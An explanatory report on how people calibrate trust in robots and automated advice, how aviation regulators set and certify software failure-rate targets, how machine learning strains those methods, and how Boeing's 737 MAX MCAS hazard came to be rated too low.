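The team had found quite different results in simulations. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments in which people recruited online had to find their way out of a virtual maze. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. In one version, they could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly, on top of about $2 for taking part. In another, the maze simulated an emergency, and they were told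 that they would survive only if they found the exit within 30 seconds.

After a round of bad guidance, the share of people who chose the robot again fell by 50% in the emergency version but by only 30% in the bonus version. People in the emergency version were also 15.1% less likely to choose the robot in the first round. In the bonus version, many people said that they had lost trust in the robot but used it again because they thought bad guidance was better than none. They were comparing the robot with having no guidance, which a question about trust does not measure.

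An imaginary death thus affected people's choices more than a real dollar did, perhaps partly because a dollar was too little to worry about. When the researchers asked some participants what motivated them most, only 53% named the bonus, while 24% wanted to finish quickly and 23% took part because they enjoyed it.

The robot's physical presence may partly explain why a pretend emergency made people choosier on a screen but more compliant in a hallway. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over video. Participants in the on-screen experiments were also asked outright whether they wanted the robot's help, which reminded them that they could say no, while the robot in the hallway simply pointed.

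Holbrook, Holman and colleagues designed a virtual-reality experiment that addresses several of these doubts in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023). A robot takes the participant round a virtual university building and lets her explore freely, so that she knows she can leave the robot at any time. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. It then advises her to hide although there are exits nearby, and finally tries to lead her towards a distant exit close to the gunman. For a comparison group, the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, which shows what people do without its advice. Every condition in the smoke experiment had a robot giving directions, so nobody knows how many of those volunteers would have taken the back exit anyway.

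The researchers report that participants take the virtual attack seriously. They plan to add suits that use electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries painful, but participants will still know that they cannot die.

### Raising the stakes

The smoke experiment varied how well the robot performed but not how much people stood to lose. Few experiments on AI advice have varied the stakes and then measured what people do. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) analysed six studies found in a November 2025 search, and only one of them manipulated the level of risk. In that experiment (Fahnenstich and colleagues, 2024), people trusted AI less, relative to a human adviser, when the risk was high, but their reliance changed less than their stated trust. When an AI adviser made errors in another of the six studies (Klingbeil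 and colleagues, 2024), people's trust in it declined modestly, and their reliance declined even less.

*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) reports an older experiment that also linked higher perceived risk to greater trust in a human adviser. Its 126 undergraduate participants had to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map of past roadside bombs pointed to one route, and an intelligence officer on video recommended another. Students who rated the risk one standard deviation higher trusted the officer 0.23 standard deviations more, on average, but trust in the map did not depend on perceived risk. The experiment can't establish that risk caused the difference, because every student faced the same task and Pearson and colleagues only asked how risky it felt.

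Lyons and Stokes (2012) varied the risk in an experiment with 40 people and found that participants relied on automation more heavily in the riskier scenarios. Pearson and colleagues point out that the human adviser's recommendations may not have been consistent from trial to trial. This could have led people to rely on the machine regardless of the risk. Lyons and Stokes also did not measure trust, so participants may have used the automation more without trusting it more.

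Driving experiments have tested risk from the machine separately from risk from the surroundings. In *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) put 36 drivers in a simulated car that kept its own lane and speed. The drivers had to steer round stopped vehicles while looking for a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. Each Q earned them a point, each crash or emergency stop lost them 25, and the best scorers won cash. Everyone drove four times, on a clear or foggy road and with collision warnings that were either always right or false 30% of the time. In preliminary results from 27 of the drivers, false warnings lowered trust in the car, while fog made little difference.

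Other experiments found that the surroundings had a larger effect, or found no consistent effect. In *No Risk No Trust*, trust was highest in low-risk driving, and people judged how risky a situation was by the type of traffic and by whether vehicles behaved abnormally. Satterfield's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, reports two experiments. Failures during training lowered people's trust in the automation, but results were mixed on whether higher risk also lowered it.

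### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for different things. A false collision warning is a fault in the car, so it should lower trust in the car. Fog cut the distance that Petersen's drivers could see from about 1,000 feet to 500, which left them 7 seconds to react to a stopped vehicle instead of 14. This raised the human's failure rate $q$ in the reliance rule, but the warnings were as accurate as before and the false-alarm rate stayed the same. The drivers therefore had no reason to trust the car less in fog, and some reason to depend on its warnings more.

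Traffic is harder to classify. He, Stapel and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, had 25 people supervise a simulated car while other vehicles cut in or braked hard in front of it. People who perceived more risk in these events also trusted the automation less. But each event was both a danger on the road and a demonstration of how well the car coped, so the risk and trust ratings partly measured the same thing.

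Under the reliance rule, higher stakes can also justify more reliance on a machine that makes fewer mistakes than its user but takes extra effort, and less reliance on one that saves effort but makes more mistakes. So the heavier reliance that Lyons and Stokes found at high risk may have been as sensible as the lower trust in AI that Fahnenstich and colleagues found. Judging whether people in either experiment adjusted correctly would require knowing how often the machine failed and how often they would have failed without it.

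Most of the losses were also imaginary or trivial. No real convoy was at risk, and Petersen's drivers could lose only points and a chance of a prize. Ethics boards rule out anything much worse. Wagner and colleagues found that the prospect of losing the sums they could offer was often not enough to make people think about risk. Wagner's 2021 review argues that researchers cannot assume laboratory results carry over to real emergencies, where people tend to be tense, confused and inattentive.

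Time pressure matters partly because it limits checking. In the convoy experiment, students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less. Pearson and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Biros and colleagues, in which people with higher workloads relied more on automation. Both findings could be true, since an overloaded person may doubt a machine but still use it if she has no time to do the work herself or check the answer.

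For the same reason, people's stated trust often differs from their behaviour. In both the bonus maze and the experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, stated trust fell more than use of the machine. A researcher with only the questionnaires would have concluded that people adjust fairly well to a machine's errors. In a study by He and colleagues, braking was a good sign of low trust in the automation, which suggests that experimenters can measure some reliance without asking people about it.

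On this evidence, people don't reliably match how much they rely on a machine to the risk without help. They usually notice when a machine fails and say they trust it less, but they often keep using it. None of these experiments shows that people demand a lower failure rate as the possible loss grows. Manufacturers would be rash to count on users' caution as a safeguard, especially in an emergency.

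Robinette thinks robots should tell people when not to trust them. A robot's message at the moment of decision can affect whether people trust it. In virtual office evacuations, Wagner's team had a robot get lost and then apologise or promise to do better. In one comparison, about 70% of participants trusted the robot if the message came just before they had to choose an exit, but only 23% did if it came straight after the mistake. A promise to do better is no evidence that the robot has improved, so a manufacturer could use the same technique to win back trust that its machine does not deserve.

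### How much trust is enough

In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to establish what a score on a trust questionnaire means. On the Human-Computer Trust Scale, people rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree with nine statements about a system's competence, its benevolence, the risk they perceive in it and the legal or other protections around it. The trust score is the average of these ratings, but before this study there was no general guide to whether a score of, say, 3.6 was too low or too high.

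The researchers showed 711 people a video about police use of facial recognition and 227 people a video about paying by face. After completing the questionnaire, participants chose one of seven phrases to describe their trust, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". For each phrase, the researchers calculated the average questionnaire score of the people who chose it, with a 95% confidence interval. They set the boundary between neighbouring phrases halfway between the two intervals. If the interval for moderate trust ended at 3.4 and the next began at 3.6, for example, the boundary would be 3.5. Some neighbouring phrases were indistinguishable in the payment study, so the researchers merged the seven categories into four.

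They recommend that trust should generally be moderate to high and treat complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust. Complete trust is a reasonable prompt to investigate, but the boundaries only translate scores into words. Participants judged hypothetical uses of the systems from a short video, and the method does not compare their trust with how often the systems fail. Complete trust in a pocket calculator is usually justified, but even moderate trust in a facial recognition system that gets a third of its matches wrong could put innocent people in jail.

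The score also averages perceived risk with competence. A person who considers a system very capable but dangerous could therefore get the same score as one who considers it mediocre and harmless, although they have reason to use it for different things. To find out whether people trust a machine enough, researchers would have to give them one with a known failure rate, measure how well they do without it, and vary how serious the consequences of a mistake are. They could then count how often people use the machine when they should not and how often they refuse it when they should use it.

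## Aircraft software and the one-in-a-billion target

Airline passengers rely on flight-control computers that they cannot judge for themselves. Regulators therefore decide on their behalf how often each system may fail, based on how a failure would affect the people on board.

### From severity to probability

Engineers seeking approval for a new airliner list its *failure conditions* and assign each to one of five severity classes. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and its occupants, such as the loss of every cockpit display, whatever combination of faults causes it. The permitted probabilities in the table below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The last column gives the matching level of DO-178C, the industry's standard for aircraft software.

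| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About $10^{-3}$ or less | D |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries, much more work for the crew | About $10^{-5}$ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, crew may not cope | About $10^{-7}$ or less | B |
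| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About $10^{-9}$ or less | A |

Each step up in severity from minor divides the permitted probability by 100, so the expected loss stays the same if each class is a hundred times as bad as the one before. The FAA expects a hazardous condition to occur at most a few times in the combined life of all aircraft of one type, and a catastrophic one never to occur.

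A calculated probability is not enough by itself. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the FAA will not accept a figure of $10^{-9}$ if experience shows that the condition can happen. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September of that year, also tightens the requirements for hidden faults, which have contributed to accidents. Suppose a backup valve can stick without anyone noticing, and the aircraft is lost if the main valve then fails. The rule allows the backup to be stuck at most one-thousandth of the time and the main valve to fail at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. Those limits together would allow a catastrophe about every 100 million flight hours, so at least one of the two figures must be lower to meet the one-in-a-billion target.

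The calculation also leaves out the probability of pilot error, which the FAA thinks no one can yet quantify. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew, engineers may assume that the crew will respond correctly. Much depended on that assumption in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Where the figure comes from

British regulators worked out the catastrophic target in the 1960s for Concorde. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a European body, later set out the reasoning in the JAA's *System Design and Analysis*. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so all the systems on an aircraft together could cause one serious accident per ten million hours. Nobody could check that total without analysing every system at once.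 The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The JAA called the assumption of 100 conditions arbitrary. The assumption still matters because engineers now apply the resulting limit to very different machines. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to use $10^{-9}$ for electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. If an air taxi had only 20 catastrophic conditions, the same limit on each would make its systems five times as safe in total as those of the assumed airliner.

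The target was originally set by comparison with existing aircraft, but it no longer changes with the accident record. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde values because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable, and that these values are not goals for the accident rate.

A large fleet can meet the one-in-a-billion target and still have catastrophes. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a calculation for 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. If one catastrophic condition has a probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the chance that it occurs at least once in that time is about 10%. If all 100 conditions were at this limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be about ten.

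### Levels of rigour

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from how often similar pumps have worn out, but software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the first day, and it fails whenever an input exposes one. The JAA considered it infeasible to assess how many errors remain in a finished program, so it left software out of the probability calculation. Instead, the severity of a failure determines how rigorously engineers have to develop and check the program.

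DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, 26 for Level D and none for Level E. The higher levels also require more checks by someone other than the developer, and more thorough testing. For example, if a line of code acts only when two conditions are both true, Level C requires the tests to run the line. At Level B, the tests must also make the decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

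Other industries use similar grades. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles and has four *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASILs). An ASIL depends on severity, *exposure* (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and *controllability* (how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm). The table ranks the levels within each standard, but levels in the same row are not equivalent.

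| IEC 61508 level | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous use | Failures per demand, for occasional use | ISO 26262 level | Situation in which a potentially fatal fault gets this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | ASIL A | Fairly common, easy to control |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | ASIL B | Very common, easy to control |
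| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | ASIL C | Very common, usually controllable |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | ASIL D | Very common, hard to control |

The controllability rating lowers a fault's ASIL when a driver could deal with the fault. A potentially fatal fault that arises in very common situations gets ASIL B if almost any driver could deal with it. In a driverless car with nobody ready to take over, the same fault could get ASIL D.

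The SIL figures are not a guarantee about software, although they can look like one. Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that they apply to a complete safety function and to random failures, while the standard classes software failures as systematic. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote the explicit warning in DO-178C that developing a program to a given level does not give it a failure rate.

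### What testing can show

By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour at 95% confidence takes about $3 \times 10^9$ hours without a failure. One computer would have to run for about 340,000 years, or 1,000 copies for 340 years.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1991), reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average to occur. It would take about 342 years to reliably distinguish this system from one ten times as likely to fail.

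Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a command and control system. After 40 failures, testing had lasted 22 times as long as the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it had lasted 70 times as long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from experiments on six programs to estimate the time needed to reach a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour. They assumed that a program received only one input a minute in service and that testers could run it at 1,000 times that speed. Removing the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would still take 19 to 66 years.

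The test hours also have to resemble real use. Ladkin describes software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would build up 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

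Faster computers have eased the shortage of test hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that engineers could now simulate very long periods of operation. But engineers may still doubt whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the test results recognises a wrong answer.

### Starting from a prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian version of the argument, which gives the assessor credit for what she already believes about a program. Suppose the program fails at a constant but unknown rate. Her beliefs about that rate take the form of a gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which works roughly as if she had already seen $a$ failures in $b$ hours. After testing the program for $t_0$ hours without a failure, she should put the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours at

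$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^a$$

An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the formula becomes $t_0/(t_0 + t)$. After 1,000 hours without a failure, she should give the program even odds of lasting another 1,000. She would need to see it run for a billion hours without a failure before giving it even odds of lasting another billion.

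A more optimistic assessor needs less testing, but only because she was nearly convinced at the start. In one example, the program must have a 50% chance of lasting a million hours, and testing stops after 1,000 hours. For an assessor with $a = 0.11$ and $b = 837$, the test would be just enough, raising her estimate of that chance from 45.8% to 50%.

Prior beliefs helped the doctors choose between two contrast agents because they had good data on a similar drug. But an estimate of a new flight-control program's reliability depends almost entirely on the prior. The people with the strongest beliefs about the program are often those who built it, and they need reasons that would persuade someone else.

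### Reasons beyond testing

A good development process is one possible source of evidence that software is reliable enough. Suppose a method has produced sufficiently reliable software in all of its $n$ previous projects, and an assessor had no opinion of it beforehand. The probability that it succeeds next time is then $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, the next program still has about an 8% chance of falling short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because few developers know whether their earlier programs met such a demanding target.

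Simple design helps because people can examine a small program more thoroughly. It also lets engineers separate the dangerous functions from the rest and reduce how much depends on any one program. British nuclear guidelines drafted in 1991 told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower failure rate must have a separate means of protection.

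Redundancy works well against worn-out parts, which tend to fail at different times. Some designers hoped to get the same benefit in software by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. Suppose each version gets one input in a million wrong. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of failure in an hour would be about one in 100 million. But Butler and Finelli calculate that if the errors coincide, the chance could be as high as one in 100.

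In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more shared errors than independence would predict. An input that confuses one team is likely to confuse another. Les Hatton later estimated from the same data that three voting versions would be five to nine times as reliable as one, a useful gain but far too small to meet the one-in-a-billion target. Limited testing can also miss shared failures. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000, a year's testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

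A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those that no tester thought of. But the proof may contain a mistake, and so may the formal description of the program and its surroundings to which it applies. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof could not yet give almost complete assurance for any real application. Daniels and Tudor argue that better tools have since made it practical. They cite a trial on automotive software seeded with 48 errors. Human reviewers and two software tools each found all 48, but a proof-based tool made by Tudor's company also found a 49th and took 60% to 80% less time. This is good evidence that proof saves work, but weaker evidence that it leaves fewer errors behind, since every method found all the seeded ones.

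Combining these kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them alone. But Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the improvement would not be dramatic, and that only a great deal of operational use could show that a program had reached $10^{-9}$.

### Good practice without a failure rate

The objection to DO-178C is that regulators require a tiny probability of failure, cannot verify that software meets it, and accept rigorous development instead. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini described this as adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". By 2011, they were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL showed about a system's reliability.

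Daniels and Tudor reply that the method has worked. The previous version of the standard, DO-178B, dates from 1992, and DO-178C changed its core very little. They write that in nearly 30 years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to such software failing to meet its requirements.

This record is stronger evidence than any test could provide. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) estimates that the world's airliners fly about 50 million hours a year. Thirty years at that rate would be 1.5 billion hours, and with no losses in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour for all the DO-178B software on an aircraft together. The real total was lower, because the fleet used to be smaller and older aircraft kept older software. But even a tenth of those hours would give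 a bound of $2 \times 10^{-8}$, well below the $10^{-7}$ that regulators originally allowed for all systems.

The record is better evidence for the standard than for any particular new program. A new program may be more complex than its predecessors, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Pilots may also have saved aircraft after software failures that were never counted. Daniels and Tudor are sceptical of predicting a program's future from its past running, but their defence of the standard relies on the same kind of prediction.

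The record also excludes software that did what its specification required. In 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software delayed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. The software met requirements that were unsafe for that landing. Daniels and Tudor consider requirements the weak link in aviation software, and cite the 737 MAX as another example. Passengers are just as exposed to a bad specification as to a coding error, so the absence of losses from coding errors understates their risk.

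In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini kept their main conclusion but changed its emphasis. They argued that the limit on what anyone could demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, and denied having fixed it at a figure such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They also argued that good practice supports the claim that a program is free of faults better than it supports the claim that the program fails at some particular low rate.

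The distinction can matter a lot over a long period. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that a program has no dangerous faults, and believe that if it has any, it would fail about once in 10,000 hours. The chance of a failure in its first hour is then one in a million, a thousand times the catastrophic limit. Yet the program has a 99% chance of running for a million hours without failing, compared with 37% for a program known to fail once per million hours on average. The assessors still have to justify the 99%. Records of how often supposedly proven properties turned out to be false would help, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that developers did not keep them.

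### Fixing faults before they kill

Bishop argues that the software may not need to be so reliable in the first place. A failure does not always cause an accident, because there may be a backup system or a pilot who can intervene. It also gives engineers a chance to find the fault and remove it from every aircraft. Let $p_{fix}$ be the probability that they succeed after any one failure. The fault will then cause $1/p_{fix}$ failures on average before it disappears. If a program has $N$ dangerous faults and each failure leads to an accident with probability $p_{acc}$, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most

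$$\frac{N \times p_{acc}}{p_{fix}}$$

In Bishop's example, a program has one dangerous fault. Engineers have a 10% chance of fixing it after each failure, and one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident. On average, the fault would cause about ten failures and 0.01 accidents if airlines ground the fleet during each attempted repair. If the aircraft keep flying and each attempt takes three months, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. Spread over 16 million hours of operation, this is about $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$ accidents per hour, close to the limit for catastrophic failures. The program itself is allowed to fail as often as once in 10,000 hours, and testers can realistically show that it meets this limit.

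Early passengers take most of the risk included in this average, and later ones benefit from what engineers learn. Until engineers fix the fault, the accident rate in this example is $10^{-7}$ per hour, 100 times the limit. Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not accept this kind of argument. He suggests using it to support a claim that a program has no dangerous faults, by showing that an accident would be unlikely even if the claim were wrong.

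That is a sensible role for it, because the inputs are uncertain. Ten dangerous faults instead of one would multiply the expected accidents by at least ten. The one-in-1,000 figure depends partly on pilots, and the FAA does not think anyone can quantify their errors. The argument still shows that passengers also rely on the people who investigate failures, which a test of the software would miss. Halving the investigators' chance of fixing a fault would at least double the expected number of accidents.

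### Machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning weakens several reasons for trusting conventional aircraft software. Under DO-178C, engineers trace each part of a program to a requirement. A neural network that recognises runways gets its behaviour from training images, so engineers cannot trace each number inside it to a requirement. Running every line of its code proves little, because nearly the same lines run for every image. Engineers also cannot easily prove that it will recognise a runway, because they have no complete formal description of how a runway looks to a camera.

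Testing therefore has to supply more of the evidence. Showing that the rate of a minor failure condition is below $10^{-3}$ per hour takes about 3,000 hours without a failure. The figure rises to about 300,000 hours for a major condition, which 100 units running continuously could complete in around four months, and to 30 million hours for a hazardous one. A network could thus qualify on testing alone for minor roles and perhaps some major ones. In a more dangerous role, it would need other evidence or a conventional system able to catch its mistakes.

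European regulators have started with systems that leave people in charge or share the work with them. In November 2025, EASA opened its first consultation on rules for AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). The proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow. EASA's approach combines an analysis of the system's trustworthiness, assurance of how developers built and trained it, attention to the people who use it, and safeguards against the remaining risk. Developers also have to define the operating conditions for the machine-learning component.

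The proposal sets out a general framework. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller places this rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety, so existing aviation is again the standard for a new technology.

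Level 1 and Level 2 describe how people and machines divide the work, not how bad a failure would be. An assistant that only gives advice could contribute to a catastrophe if an overloaded crew followed bad advice from it. The experiments on robots and automated advice give little reason to expect a crew to stop relying on it after a few mistakes.

In 2024, the US FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI, in which it favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. SAE International, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have also worked on a joint standard for developing machine-learning systems for aircraft. In its roadmap, the FAA distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in operation. This difference matters when a failure rate is based on experience. Daniels and Tudor note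 that changing a program restarts the count of failure-free hours unless engineers can show that the earlier hours still apply. A network that changed itself after every flight might therefore never build up enough hours to establish a failure rate.

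## The Boeing 737 MAX and a hazard rated too low

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a flight-control function called MCAS reacted to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing had rated this hazard "major", two classes below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

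### What MCAS did

The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines. A wing stalls if its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. On the MAX, the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when this angle was already high. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to make the plane handle like earlier 737s. If the angle of attack rose too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

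Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older function called speed trim. These records appear in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new.

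The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would push again five seconds after they released the switches. An earlier version on a US Air Force tanker used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

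### How the hazard came to be "major"

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reviewed Boeing's analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it expected the activation to reduce control or add to the crew's work, but not to destroy the aircraft. Safety rules allow a single fault to cause a major condition but not a catastrophic one, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out the single-sensor design.

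Boeing assumed that pilots would easily notice the stabiliser moving and immediately correct it. If it kept moving, Boeing expected them to recognise a *runaway stabiliser*, a fault they had trained for, and switch off the electric motor that drives it. Boeing allowed four seconds for this response, one to recognise the fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would have moved only about 1.1 degrees by then, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome.

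The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities, reported that it found no studies supporting the figure. The guidance's three-second reaction time dated back decades, to when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected.

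Boeing's pilots tested the hazard in a simulator that reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor fault that would cause it. On a real flight, a false high reading from that sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. An airline crew would therefore have to interpret several symptoms that seemed unrelated, instead of the single clear one the test pilots saw.

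Boeing also had evidence that four seconds could be too short. In 2012, two of its pilots faced a runaway stabiliser during a tight turn in a simulator. One recovered after about four seconds with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether to rate the hazard catastrophic, on the assumption "that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing settled on "hazardous" for such manoeuvres. It recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing them with the FAA.

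Even the hazardous rating had little effect. It required a probability of at most $10^{-7}$ per flight hour, but Boeing's calculation assumed that the aircraft would be in such manoeuvres only one-thousandth of the time. MCAS itself could therefore malfunction once in 10,000 hours and still meet the requirement, which is ten times as often as the major rating allowed. JATR objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating the probability of a failure.

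### A stronger function and an old analysis

MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The higher limit on stabiliser movement made the pilots' response time much more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have reached the old limit in just over two seconds, so a pilot who reacted in ten seconds would have had no more movement to correct than one who reacted in four. Under the new limit, the slower pilot would have to correct 2.5 degrees, compared with 1.1 for the faster one. Repeated activations could move the stabiliser further.

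Boeing's pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept its rating of "major". Boeing did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures, which it had completed before the change. In that analysis, engineers had identified a false reading from one sensor as a possibility but judged that they did not need to analyse it. The hazard description still gave the old limit on the stabiliser's movement. JATR found that Boeing had also not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to include the extension to low speeds.

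In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his corrections, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Engineers and test pilots decided that repeated activation was no worse than a single activation, but did not record their reasoning in the formal certification documents. The chief project engineer later told House investigators that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

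The FAA was in a poor position to catch these mistakes. It had planned to approve the stabiliser's safety analysis itself, but in December 2016 it delegated the approval to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. JATR concluded that the FAA's specialists did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. If they had known more, they would probably have demanded a separate review and discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

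Pilots knew even less about MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and asked the FAA for permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual, saying that it operated only far outside normal flight. Most MAX pilots did not learn that MCAS existed until after the first crash.

### The crashes and the FAA's estimate

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each push but only partly corrected the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, they switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely.

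In an emergency directive on 7 November, the FAA told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure but did not mention MCAS. In December, FAA analysts estimated that, even with the directive, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes if Boeing did not fix MCAS. They expected these crashes to kill over 2,900 people during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the agency expected by July 2019.

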